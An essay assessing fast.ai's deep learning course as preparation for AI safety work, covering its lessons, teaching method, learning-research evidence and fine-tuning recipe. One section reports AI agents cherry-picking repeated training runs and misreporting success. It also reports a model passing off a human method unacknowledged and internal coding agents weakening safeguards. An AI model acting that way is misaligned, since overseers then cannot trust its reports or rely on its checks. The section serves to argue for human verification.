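# fast.ai's Practical Deep Learning for Coders as a starting point for AI safety research

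## The fast.ai course and the work of a safety experimenter

Practical Deep Learning for Coders is a free online course that teaches programmers to train neural networks, AI systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The course is made by fast.ai, which Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded in 2016 and, according to AIhub's *fast.ai release new courses and more* (2020), funded themselves. According to their biographies in *About fast.ai*, Howard had been president of Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions, and its top-ranked competitor for two years, while Thomas has a doctorate in mathematics and was an early engineer at Uber.

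fast.ai aimed to make deep learning widely accessible. Howard (2024), in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, recalls a worry that AI would increase inequality if only a small elite understood it. The course was not meant for AI safety research, but much of that research now consists of experiments on neural networks, and a programmer who wants to run them has to learn how training works. It is not obvious that this course is a good place to learn that, because it dates from 2022 and most of its examples use pictures and tables, while safety researchers mostly work on chat models.

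Learners need about a year of coding experience, preferably in Python, and high-school mathematics. Howard sets no other condition on the course's home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, and promises to teach the necessary calculus and linear algebra along the way. Each lesson has a video of around 90 minutes and comes with notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code the reader can run and change. Most lessons also go with part of a book that Howard co-wrote, which is sold in print but free to read as notebooks. For the first lesson, Howard tells learners in *Getting started* to watch the video, run the notebook, read the chapter and take any questions to the fast.ai forum. He warns that people who skip the notebooks will get far less out of the course. The course presents a working model in the first few minutes and teaches the foundations later, the reverse of the usual university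 order.

Learners can do all this without paying anything. Training a network usually takes a graphics processor (GPU), which learners can use through the free options at Kaggle or Paperspace Gradient. Howard advises against training on a home computer unless the owner already knows Linux administration and GPU drivers well. The software is also free. Learners use PyTorch, the general-purpose library in which most research code is written, and fastai, the organisation's own library, which adds simpler commands on top of PyTorch. They use Hugging Face's Transformers library for text and Gradio for small web interfaces.

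### Editions and contents

Howard (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019*, called that year's course the third version and told learners to expect seven lessons of about two hours, each with some ten hours of assignments. The 2020 edition followed the book chapter by chapter, and its website, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*, is still online. Howard (2022), in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*, announced a complete rewrite, which took two years, was recorded at the University of Queensland, and is the current Part 1. It has more hands-on exploration, with learners building small graphical tools to adjust decision trees and simple classifiers by hand. Howard put the audience for the earlier editions in the hundreds of thousands and the video views at over six million, though neither figure measures how many people finished.

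fast.ai gives two different lengths for Part 1. Howard counts nine lessons on the home page and in the launch post, yet the launch post describes only eight, and Part 2 starts at lesson 9. The ninth is most likely *Bonus: Data ethics*, a lecture that Thomas recorded in 2020 for the previous edition. The page for lesson 8, *Convolutions (CNNs)*, has a link to it under the label "Special extra". Nobody at fast.ai seems to have spelled this out, but eight numbered lessons plus Thomas's lecture do make nine, and a learner who stops after lesson 8 has missed none of the technical material.

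| Lesson | Title | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting started | Train an image classifier (bird or forest?) and use it |
| 2 | Deployment | Collect their own data, train on it, put the model on the web |
| 3 | Neural net foundations | Study gradient descent and the simple functions that make up a network |
| 4 | Natural language (NLP) | Adapt a ready-made language model to rate how similar two patent phrases are |
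| 5 | From-scratch model | Write a network and its training loop, using passenger data from the Titanic |
| 6 | Random forests | Build decision trees and forests of them, a non-neural method for tables; start on a Kaggle image competition |
| 7 | Collaborative filtering | Predict missing film ratings, first with linear algebra and then with a network |
| 8 | Convolutions (CNNs) | Look inside embeddings and image networks |
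| Extra | Data ethics | Watch Thomas's lecture on case studies of harm and responsibility |

Some lessons are more relevant to research on chat models than others. *Natural Language (NLP)* is the only one mainly about text. *Neural net foundations* and *From-scratch model* cover mechanisms common to every neural network, so a safety researcher needs them whatever the model. *Deployment* and *Collaborative filtering* are less relevant, although the habit of assembling a dataset by hand, which learners first practise in lesson 2, matters a good deal.

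Part 2 runs from lesson 9 to lesson 25, *Latent diffusion*, and has over 30 hours of video, according to *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion* (Howard, 2023). Learners start from plain Python, write a small training framework called miniai, and use it to build most of Stable Diffusion, a system that makes images by removing noise step by step. The topics listed in *Part 2 overview* also include optimisers, transformers and ways to inspect a network as it runs.

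For an earlier version of Part 2, Howard (2018), in *Launching Cutting Edge Deep Learning for Coders*, asked only for the same year of coding and high-school mathematics. For the current version, Howard recommends that people first finish Part 1 or be able to do the equivalent, which includes writing a training loop from scratch and performing respectably in Kaggle competitions.

### The course in late 2026

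The 2022 edition is still the current one. The home page still carries a "New!" notice for Part 2, which came out in April 2023, and fast.ai has released no later version of either part. In November 2024 Howard announced that fast.ai was joining Answer.AI, a research company that Howard also runs, and acknowledged that there had been no new course in over two years. (That count presumably starts when the teaching of Part 2 began, in 2022.)

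Howard moved on from the course because the way to make AI accessible had changed. When fast.ai started, that meant teaching people to train their own models. Large language models have since let people use AI without knowing how training works, much as the iPhone let them use the internet without knowing its protocols. So the newer course, How To Solve It With Code, teaches people to work with an AI assistant in small steps, and its platform, Solveit, charges by use. Howard's argument is sound for most people who want to build things with AI, but it is much weaker for safety researchers, who often need to know what training did to a model.

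Howard began the final lesson of Part 2 by explaining that the class would not quite finish Stable Diffusion (transcript, *Lesson 25*). The class had yet to cover CLIP, the component that connects text with images, which Howard was saving for the next part of the course, on natural language. That part, which would have been the most useful one for safety work, has not appeared.

The forum is still active, though quiet. In November 2026 learners were asking questions and posting projects, including a film recommender that one learner had rebuilt to predict restaurant ratings, and the official thread for lesson 3 had a new reply on November 19. Some members complain about spam.

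Much of the recent forum discussion is about getting the notebooks to run. In *Lesson 1 official topic*, newcomers in 2026 report that the first notebook no longer runs as supplied. The package it uses for image search has a new name. One of the GPUs that Kaggle offers, the P100, is too old for the version of PyTorch that Kaggle installs. The training step fails under Python 3.14, with an error that doesn't occur under Python 3.12. A beginner may therefore start the course with an error that has nothing to do with deep learning. Other learners have posted fixes for all of these problems, and the thread opens with a link to a working notebook from November 2025, so they shouldn't stop anyone for long.

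### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them, and a model with one parameter is enough to show how.

Let the model predict y by multiplying x by a parameter w, and let w start at 1. The training data contains the example x = 2, y = 6. The model predicts 2, which is too low. The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is; using the squared error, it is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes. Here it is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. The update rule is

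new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.3, w leaps to 5.8, the prediction overshoots to 11.6, and the loss goes up to 31.36. Further steps at that rate make things worse each time.

A real network differs mainly in scale. It may have billions of parameters, and the computer calculates all their gradients at once. It also averages the gradients over a group of examples, called a batch, before each update. If the batch above also included x = 1, y = 3, whose gradient is −4, the average would be −10 and w would move to 1.5. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 updates per epoch. The cycle of prediction, loss, gradient and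 update is called the training loop.

A series of steps that only multiply and add is equivalent to a single such step, so networks apply a simple nonlinear function between layers. The most common one in the course is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output, before and after these functions, are its activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations vary with the input.

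A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, accidents and errors included, and then do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and it is why a low loss on the training data does not prove that a model will do well on new data. Experimenters usually guard against it with a validation set, which is data they hold back from training and use only to measure performance. If the loss keeps falling on the training data while it rises on the validation set, the model is overfitting.

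Few people now train a model from random parameters. They take a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. This is called fine-tuning, and learners do it in the first lesson.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. A transformer is a type of network that processes a sequence of tokens and lets each position draw on information from others, weighted by what the tokens are. Most chat models are decoder-only language models, which are transformers that predict each next token from the tokens before it. Their loss is high when they give a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The update rule is essentially the one above.

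### What safety experimenters do

A safety experiment is an empirical study of how an AI model behaves, what it represents internally or how training changes it, done to make such models safer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to flatter its users also makes it less honest about other things. She downloads an open model, meaning one whose parameters are public, and writes or generates a few thousand flattering replies. She fine-tunes one copy of the model on those and a second copy on neutral replies, so that she can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of further training in general. Then she builds an evaluation, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and runs it on both copies and on the original. The scores come back within the hour. She spends the next day or two reading the outputs and finds, say, that her scoring rule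 has counted polite refusals as lies, so she fixes the rule and runs the evaluation again. Late in the week she records the activations at several layers while the model answers, and trains a small classifier on them to see whether they differ between flattering and frank answers. If they do, she can alter those activations as the model runs and check whether the flattery goes away.

Not every week includes all of this, and some researchers never study a model's internals while others do little else. But the model is nearly always a decoder-only language model, the training is nearly always fine-tuning, and the code is mostly PyTorch and Hugging Face libraries. Writing the training run takes less time than a newcomer might expect. More time goes into the data, the comparison, and working out whether a surprising number is a discovery or a bug, so a course that teaches models several years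 out of date can still prepare someone for a good part of the week.

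## Working code first, theory later: how the course teaches and what studies of learning say

fast.ai's name for putting a working model first and the foundations later is top-down teaching. Gradient descent, which is the update rule applied over and over, is a good example, because learners meet it three times in Part 1 and understand more of it each time.

### Gradient descent in three passes

The lesson 1 notebook downloads photographs of birds and forests, combines them with a pretrained image network, and trains the network with one command, `fine_tune`. That command runs many steps of gradient descent, but the learner sees only a short table of losses and error rates, followed by a prediction for a photograph.

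In lesson 3, Howard takes the curve 3x² + 2x + 1, adds random noise to some points on it, and asks learners to recover the curve by moving a slider for each parameter in ax² + bx + c. At first they judge the fit by eye. Then the notebook adds a loss, the mean absolute error, which is the average vertical distance between the curve and the points. Learners move one slider, check whether the loss drops, and go on to the next. They soon have to return to the first, because the best value of a depends on b and c. Doing this by hand is already tedious with three parameters and would be impractical with a million, so learners can see why they need gradients when Howard introduces them.

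Three points without noise can show the calculation. At x = −1, 1 and 2, the true curve is at 2, 6 and 17. With a, b and c all set to 1, the model predicts 1, 3 and 7, so the mean absolute error is (1 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 4.67. Every prediction is too low. Raising a slightly lifts each prediction by x² times as much, so the gradient for a is minus the average of x², or −2. For b it is minus the average of x, about −0.67, and for c it is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update takes a to 1.2, b to 1.07 and c to 1.1, and the loss falls to 4.12. All three sliders move at once, and a moves furthest because it has the most influence on the error.

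In lesson 5, learners write the whole training loop themselves to predict which passengers survived the Titanic. They start with a simple model, then extend it to a neural network and keep the same loop.

Writing the loop exposes learners to details that `fine_tune` handles for them. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one, so the loop has to reset the gradients to zero after every update. If a learner forgets that line, the program still runs. In the three-point example, the faulty loop even looks better at first, with a loss of 0.62 after four updates, compared with 2.49 for the correct loop. Then it overshoots, and two updates later its loss is back above 3. Someone who has only used `fine_tune` would struggle to guess the cause.

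### Why fast.ai teaches in this order

fast.ai has taught this way since it began. Announcing the first course in *A unique path to deep learning expertise*, Howard (2016) promised a near state-of-the-art image model in seven lines of code within the first half-hour. According to the 2018 edition's page, *About this course*, learners would use deep learning in the first week, start to find out why it works in the second, and spend much more time on writing effective code than on mathematical formalism. On the current home page, *Practical Deep Learning*, Howard says the class digs into how the tools are made, and then how the tools behind those tools are made. He wants learners to have a purpose they can grasp intuitively before they manipulate symbols.

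Howard and Thomas owe much of this approach to David Perkins, an education professor at Harvard. In *Making Learning Whole* (2009), Perkins argues that students should play the "whole game" from the start, in a junior version if necessary. Children learn baseball this way. They play short, clumsy games with most of the real rules, and batting practice makes sense to them because they know what batting is for. Schools often teach the elements of a subject for years before students use them, a habit Perkins calls "elementitis".

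Thomas thinks elementitis mainly harms motivation. Students find the elements dull when they can't see where each one fits, and many give up before the interesting part. Thomas suspects this helps explain why children's intrinsic motivation declines between the third and eighth grades, although children also change in many other ways at that age. The argument is more persuasive for adults who study alone in the evening, since only their own interest keeps them going.

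The baseball comparison is imperfect. A child in a junior game can see the pitch, the swing and the run. A learner who calls `fine_tune` plays the whole game in the sense that she ends up with a model, but she doesn't see most of the steps that produce it. For her, lesson 5 is closer to the whole game than lesson 1 is.

### What studies of learning support

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), a review of earlier research, makes the best-known case against letting beginners find things out for themselves. People can hold only a few new items in working memory at a time. When beginners have to search for a solution, the search takes up most of their working memory and leaves little for noticing the pattern that would help next time. Experts can cope because they already have whole patterns stored in long-term memory. Kirschner and colleagues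 therefore recommend that teachers show beginners fully what to do and withdraw the help as they improve.

Kirschner and colleagues criticise teaching that lacks guidance, but fast.ai's notebooks provide plenty of it, even though the course starts from projects and postpones theory. Howard supplies working code, explains it on video, and only then asks for changes, so nobody in lesson 1 has to discover how to train a classifier. The criticism does apply later, when Howard sends learners off to build something of their own. A beginner whose own dataset produces an unfamiliar error has to search for a solution without guidance, as Kirschner and colleagues warn against.

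The research on worked examples is closer to what the course does. A worked example is a problem with a step-by-step solution, and the typical experiment compares students who study such solutions with students who solve the same problems unaided. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) found that students who studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but had no advantage on problems of a different form. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, which means the average student in the examples group does better than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

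Worked examples are useful because they show the steps, but in lesson 1 the steps are inside the library, so a learner who runs the notebook sees only the problem and the answer. The notebooks for lessons 3 and 5 show the working line by line, so the evidence supports them much better. Sweller and Cooper also failed to find transfer to different kinds of problems, so learning to rerun the bird classifier on dogs may not prepare someone to train a language model on flattering replies.

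Some evidence also supports letting students struggle first. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies, with 166 comparisons, of students who attempted a problem before being taught the concept it required and students who had the lesson first. The problem might be, for example, to invent a measure of how consistent an athlete is before learning about standard deviation. Students who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and by up to 0.58 in studies that closely followed Kapur's own design, which he calls productive failure. Children in the second to fifth grades did better with the lesson first.

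Top-down teaching and Kapur's method both put practice before theory, but Kapur's students had to produce their own solutions, mostly wrong ones, and the teacher then built the lesson on their mistakes. In lesson 1, learners run Howard's code without attempting a solution of their own, so Sinha and Kapur's result doesn't support it. The result does give some support to the sliders in lesson 3, where learners search for the best fit by hand before they see the efficient method. The book that accompanies the course follows Kapur's method more closely. Before it explains how a program could tell a handwritten 3 from a 7, it asks readers to put the book down and sketch a method of their own, and readers who skip this exercise miss the part that the evidence favours.

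These findings conflict less than they seem to. All the students in Sinha and Kapur's comparisons eventually got proper instruction, so the result doesn't support unguided discovery. The best kind of help also changes as people learn. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga et al., 2003) collects experiments where detailed guidance helped beginners but became useless, or a hindrance, once they knew more. A sensible way to work through a fast.ai lesson would be to read and run the notebook as supplied, predict what a change will do, make the change, and finally rebuild the notebook from scratch.

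All of this evidence is indirect. Most participants in these studies were school pupils or undergraduates learning mathematics and science, often for a few hours, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of fast.ai with a course that starts with the mathematics. The research supports particular exercises in the course more strongly than it supports teaching code before theory.

### How many people finish

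If top-down teaching keeps people motivated, more of them should finish the course. The usual completion rate for free online courses is low. *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (Jordan, 2015) found a median completion rate of 12.6% of those enrolled, with individual courses ranging from 0.7% to 52.1%. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) used records of all the courses Harvard and MIT had run on edX, and put completion in 2017–18 at about 3% overall and 46% among people who had paid for a certificate. About half of those who registered never opened the course, so the 3% figure partly reflects how easy it is to enrol.

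Nobody can calculate such a rate for fast.ai from public figures, because the course needs no registration and gives no certificate, so there is no record of who started or finished. fast.ai also doesn't break down its six million video views by lesson. A speaker in *USF Deep Learning Info 2020*, a recorded information session, put the online audience at two or three hundred thousand. Dividing the views by that audience gives twenty or thirty views per person, but this is a poor measure of attendance because the two numbers come from different years and the views include several editions, repeat viewings and people who left after a minute.

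YouTube view counts don't show how many people learned to train a network, mainly because a view is no evidence that anyone opened the notebook. Views may well fall sharply from lesson 1 to lesson 8, but some people leave because they are lost and others because they have learned what they came for. Early lessons also attract people who never meant to take the course.

### Does writing training code by hand still pay?

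When Howard recorded Part 1, learners who wanted a training loop had to write or copy one. Now an AI agent can write it from a one-sentence description. Learners can therefore get help with every exercise, but the skill they are practising may no longer be worth much.

The best evidence on the first point is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

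The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) They were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest this is because people without AI ran into a median of three errors during the task and had to resolve them, while people with AI ran into one.

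They also watched the screen recordings, and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
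| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who scored better may simply have been more curious programmers. Among people who used the assistant's code, those who retyped it did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. So copying out Howard's notebooks by hand, as beginners are often advised to do, may help little unless the learner also works out what each line does.

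The study covers one library, Trio, and one hour of work, followed immediately by a quiz for people who had no particular reason to remember what they had learned. That isn't enough to prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, which is how the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, noticed readers were treating it within two days. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, far more than a fast.ai beginner with one year. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents would harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents need even less from the user, but they didn't test any.

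Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for people who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked.

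Studies repeatedly find that learners who ask for explanations do better than those who don't, but nearly all of them chose to ask, so it isn't yet clear how much of their advantage comes from asking. Asking takes almost no effort, so a learner can reasonably act as if it helps.

Shen and Tamkin's work also suggests how to handle the broken notebooks that fast.ai's newcomers now meet. In a pilot, people without AI lost much of their time to Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study to keep participants' effort on Trio. By the same reasoning, a fast.ai learner can let an assistant deal with a renamed package or an incompatible GPU, and work through the errors that come from misunderstanding the model or the data herself. This may take some discipline, since in another pilot 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it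 anyway.

### The case for leaving it to the agents

Whether the skill is still worth having depends on how much of the work agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this for the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the growth may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, not from greater ability.

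Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Watching a run is close to what Part 1 learners do when they study a table of losses. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents.

A newcomer could reasonably conclude that writing training loops is a poor use of time. Even before agents, few safety researchers wrote their own, because the Hugging Face libraries supply good ones. The time might be better spent designing comparisons, reading model outputs, or learning to give agents precise instructions. Agents have half mastered the skill this autumn, and may have fully mastered it by the time the learner finds a job.

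### The case for writing it at least once

Agents also report on their own work, and those reports can contain errors that only someone who understands training will catch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial, general training. Their results were compared with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

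Both models nonetheless reported success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This can raise the reported score because chance affects training, for instance through the order of the examples. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and repeated runs typically vary by about one point either way. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5, and a write-up that omits the other nine will make the method seem to work. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

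Newer models did better, though they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without saying so. Even then, no model fully matched the original. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much of research it isn't.

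Owen and Bye had to check everything the models submitted. Such checking matters even more in safety research, because people may rely on a safeguard after an agent overstates how well it works, whereas an overstated gain in accuracy wastes some money. In a related case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

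A researcher can do all this without writing training code every day, but she needs to know what ought to happen in a run so that she can ask how many runs there were, whether the comparison model had the same amount of training, and why the loss fell so fast. People can learn that by reading, but Shen and Tamkin's debugging result suggests that they learn it better by making mistakes and fixing them. The loop in lesson 5 is also short, so it makes sense for a future safety researcher to write it once without help, break it on purpose in a few ways, and let agents write most of the loops after that. The case for the much longer reconstruction in Part 2 is weaker on these grounds and depends more on the kind of research she plans to do.

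### fast.ai's own answer

Howard and Thomas both argue that programmers should understand their code. In *Build to Last* (2025), Howard worries about junior engineers who build programs with AI without understanding the solutions, and about chief executives who boast of 10,000 lines of AI-written code a day. Vibe coding means using AI to generate large amounts of complex code, often without intending anyone to read it. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), Thomas goes further than Howard and compares the experience to gambling.

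On some slot machines, a player can bet 20 cents, get 15 back, and hear celebratory sounds, so that a loss feels like a win. Gambling researchers call the absorbed state this produces "dark flow". It resembles the satisfying concentration of skilled work, but Thomas argues that vibe coding lacks the clear signs skilled work gives of how well one is doing. The code piles up, the agent looks busy, and the programmer may learn only weeks later that the result is full of bugs or too tangled to change. The faulty training loop would fit this description well, since its training loss fell substantially for four steps.

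Some of the essay's evidence is now dated. Thomas relies on a study by the evaluator METR in which developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them by 19%. Birchtree's *The data has changed* objects that METR explicitly declined to generalise to most developers, and that the tools in the study are out of date. METR ran the study in early 2025, and the OpenAI figures describe far more capable agents. Thomas also dismisses forecasts of rapid improvement as guesswork, which looks less justified after OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of tasks between March and October. The point that people can misjudge how much AI is helping them holds up better. A beginner has nothing to compare against, and so is probably less likely than an experienced developer to notice the mistake.

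The newer course, How To Solve It With Code, is designed to address these worries. Howard named it after *How to Solve It* (1945), in which the mathematician George Pólya divides problem solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Learners write a line or two of code, run it and look at the result before going on. The AI assistant has access to the same notebook and can explain or suggest, but the learner controls each step. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's study worked in a similar way without being told to, although nobody has tested the course itself in that way. Howard and Thomas also have a commercial interest in the method, because their company sells access to the platform.

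The newer course teaches general programming and problem solving, so it can't replace the lessons on gradient descent. But its method doesn't need a special platform. A learner can open the lesson 5 notebook beside any chat assistant, ask the assistant for explanations and hints but no code, and predict each result before running the cell.

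## How the course trains a model, and what carries over to language models

The training loop that learners write in lesson 5 applies one constant learning rate to every parameter. The `fine_tune` command from lesson 1 runs the same kind of loop, but it keeps most parameters fixed at first, gives different layers different learning rates, and changes those rates at every update. fast.ai settled on this approach between 2017 and 2020, mostly for image models and for a type of language model that few people still use. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model today has to make the same decisions, but the best choices are often different.

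### What `fine_tune` does

Learners start from a pretrained image network, such as the small ResNet-18 used in lesson 1. According to *Vision learner*, a page of fastai's documentation, the library cuts off the network's last layers and keeps the rest, called the body. It then adds a head, a few new layers that turn the body's output into a prediction for the learner's own categories, such as bird or forest. With ResNet-18, the body has about 11 million parameters and the head about half a million.

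The head starts with random parameters, so its first predictions are guesses. If the whole network trained at full speed from the start, the head's mistakes would also change the body's parameters and could spoil what they learned in pretraining. `fine_tune` therefore trains in two stages. *Hyperparam schedule*, another page of the documentation, gives the current default settings.

In the first stage, fastai freezes the body, so training doesn't change its parameters, except those in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The head trains for one epoch, at a learning rate that climbs to 0.002.

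In the second stage, fastai unfreezes the body, halves the rate to 0.001, and trains everything for as many epochs as the learner asked for. Only the head gets the full 0.001. The earliest layers get a hundredth of that, or 0.00001. fastai divides ResNet-18 into three groups of layers, and the middle group gets 0.0001. In general, if there are n groups, numbered from 0 at the input,

rate of group k = lowest rate × 100^(k / (n − 1))

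so each group's rate is the same multiple of the one before. The early layers of an image network mostly detect edges, colours and textures, which help with almost any photograph. The later layers are more specific to the original task and need to change more.

fastai's default optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each update moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. In the second stage, a parameter in the earliest layers therefore moves about a hundredth as far per update as one in the head.

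`fine_tune(3)` trains for four epochs because it adds a frozen epoch to the three requested, so comparing it with three epochs of another method would be slightly unfair. fastai splits many newer image models into only two groups, the body and the head, so the entire body trains at the lowest learning rate.

### How the learning rate changes during a run

Within each stage, the rate follows what fastai calls the one-cycle schedule. It rises to a maximum and then falls almost to zero, along two halves of a cosine curve. If p is the fraction of the rise or fall that is complete, then

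rate = start + (end − start) × (1 − cos(πp)) / 2

In the second stage of `fine_tune`, the rate starts at a fifth of its maximum, rises for the first 30% of the updates, and ends at a hundred-thousandth of the maximum. With ResNet-18 and the default settings, this gives:

| Progress through the second stage | Early layers | Middle layers | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.000002 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
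| 15% | 0.000006 | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |
| 30% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 65% | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| End | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The slow start, or warm-up, gives Adam time to estimate the typical size of each gradient before it takes long steps. The decay at the end lets the parameters settle, since long steps would keep overshooting the lowest point. fastai also varies momentum, which controls how much the direction of earlier updates affects the next one. Momentum falls from 0.95 to 0.85 while the learning rate rises, then returns to 0.95.

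In the frozen stage, the learning rate rises for 99% of the epoch, so nearly the whole stage is warm-up. Learners can also call `fit_one_cycle` directly, for example to train a network from scratch. The learning rate then starts at 1/25 of its maximum and rises for the first quarter of the run.

### The learning rate finder

The default maximum doesn't suit every model and dataset, so fastai has a command, `lr_find`, that helps learners choose one. It saves the model, then trains on one batch at a time, starting with a rate of 0.0000001 and multiplying it by a constant after every batch, so that it would reach 10 after 100 batches. The constant is

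(10 / 0.0000001)^(1/100) = 10^0.08 ≈ 1.2

so the rate goes up by about 20% per batch, or tenfold every 12 or 13 batches. Adding a constant would work badly. The rate would have to rise by 0.1 each time, and the very first increase would jump over every value that is normally useful.

The command records the loss and stops early if it climbs to four times its lowest value. It then restores the saved model and plots the loss against the rate. The curve is usually flat at first, because the steps are too small to matter, then falls and eventually rises sharply. In the one-parameter example from earlier, any rate above 0.25 makes each error larger than the last, and the command would pass 0.25 after 80 increases.

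A learner picks a learning rate where the loss is still falling, well before it starts to rise. The rate at the lowest point of the curve is too high, because training is about to become unstable there. fastai can also suggest a rate by any of four rules, but their suggestions vary widely, from 0.009 to 0.158 in the documentation's example. In one of the course's notebooks, two of the rules suggest 0.0008 and 0.003, and Howard trains at 0.01, explaining that the finder tends to be conservative. The finder helps a learner get the order of magnitude right, but choosing the exact rate takes judgement.

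### Where the recipe came from

Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory devised the original version of the finder and the one-cycle schedule. In *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, Smith (2015) raised the learning rate in equal steps over several epochs and plotted accuracy instead of loss. For a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, the test took eight epochs, or 4,000 batches, compared with 100 batches in fastai. Accuracy began to improve at a rate of about 0.001 and became erratic above 0.006.

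Smith then let the rate rise and fall repeatedly between those two values, halving the range after each cycle and later lowering both limits. The network reached 81.4% accuracy in 25,000 updates instead of 70,000. The benefit was smaller with Adam. After 70,000 updates, Adam with a cyclical rate reached 81.1%, slightly worse than Adam with a fixed rate. Most people who fine-tune language models use Adam or a close variant, so they have less to gain from cycles than Smith's main result suggests.

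Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, replaced the repeated cycles with a single cycle with a very high maximum learning rate, and trained some networks about ten times faster than usual. They argue that high learning rates help prevent overfitting, so other measures against it have to be relaxed. Smith repeats the advice in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018), and warns that too low a rate can lead to overfitting.

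According to Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, no academic venue had accepted the work on super-convergence and no major library included it. After Howard discussed it in class, Sylvain Gugger, a student who later became co-author of the fastai library, implemented it for fastai within a day. Howard and Gugger (2020), in *fastai*, describe one-cycle training as a recent best practice that few other libraries offered by default.

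#### DAWNBench

fast.ai's study group tested the method in DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. The best CIFAR-10 entry at the time took a little over an hour to reach 94%. With super-convergence the group got there in about 15 minutes, and in under three once they had changed the network and spread the work over eight GPUs. They also won the prize for the cheapest run, at $0.26.

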